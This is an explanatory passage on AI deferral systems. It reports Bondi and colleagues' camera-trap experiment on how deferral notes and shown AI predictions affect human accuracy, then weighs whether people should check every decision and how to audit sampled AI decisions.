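Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which could be distant or well hidden. The AI was about 97% accurate overall, and the deferral system passed only 1% of photographs to people, those where the AI's score fell in an uncertain range. The researchers estimated that this would cut a month's checking from about 300 hours to 3.

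In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 photographs that the system would have deferred to a person. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: no information about the AI, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both the note and the prediction.

People were right about 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred (p < .001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. This explanation is a guess, because they didn't record how long people took.

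Showing the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% (p = .003). Compared with no message, the prediction by itself raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, which left fewer wrong answers for its correct predictions to change.

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's probability on uncertain cases, and those in Bondi and colleagues' study did worse when they saw its prediction. In both tasks, a system could hand a case to a person without showing the AI's answer, as the breast-screening system Vara does for scans in its middle range. Telling people why they received the case is easy and may help.

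The 3.5-point benefit of the note may not carry over to other settings. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. In their study, photographs with the note were mixed with an equal number without it. In a working deferral system, people would see only the cases the AI had deferred, so the note would no longer distinguish hard cases from ordinary ones, and any extra concentration might fade.

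### Should a person still check every decision?

One reason to keep a person involved in every decision is accountability. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person who can explain the decision and change it. The law can also require human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make the final decision, even in fact-checking.

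Another reason is that deferral relies on measured accuracy. The thresholds come from past cases with known answers, and the AI may do worse when new cases look different. Counting right and wrong answers also gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. A person who looks at every case may notice problems that nobody thought to measure. They may also catch mistakes the AI was confident about, as radiologists did with some scans that Vara had marked normal.

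These arguments assume that the person exercises some judgment. Someone who approves whatever the AI suggests can't explain the decision any better than the AI can, and won't catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues' participants adopted the AI's wrong suggestions in 61% of cases, so a human check can miss many of the AI's mistakes. A nominal human decision-maker may even make accountability worse, because the person takes the blame for a decision that the organisation's software effectively made.

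People can also trust their own judgment too much instead of copying the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did this, and as a result they were less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that wants independent judgment on every case has to accept that people will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. That may be acceptable for decisions about someone's liberty, where a person's reasons matter as well as the outcome, but it is harder to justify for sorting photographs of wildlife.

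An organisation that lets the AI decide some cases alone can still have people check a random sample of them. If the AI's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, a sample of 50 decisions would contain about five errors instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. A sample of 400 would contain about 40 instead of 20, which would be very unlikely to be chance. The checkers should answer before they see the AI's decision, because otherwise they may copy its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.
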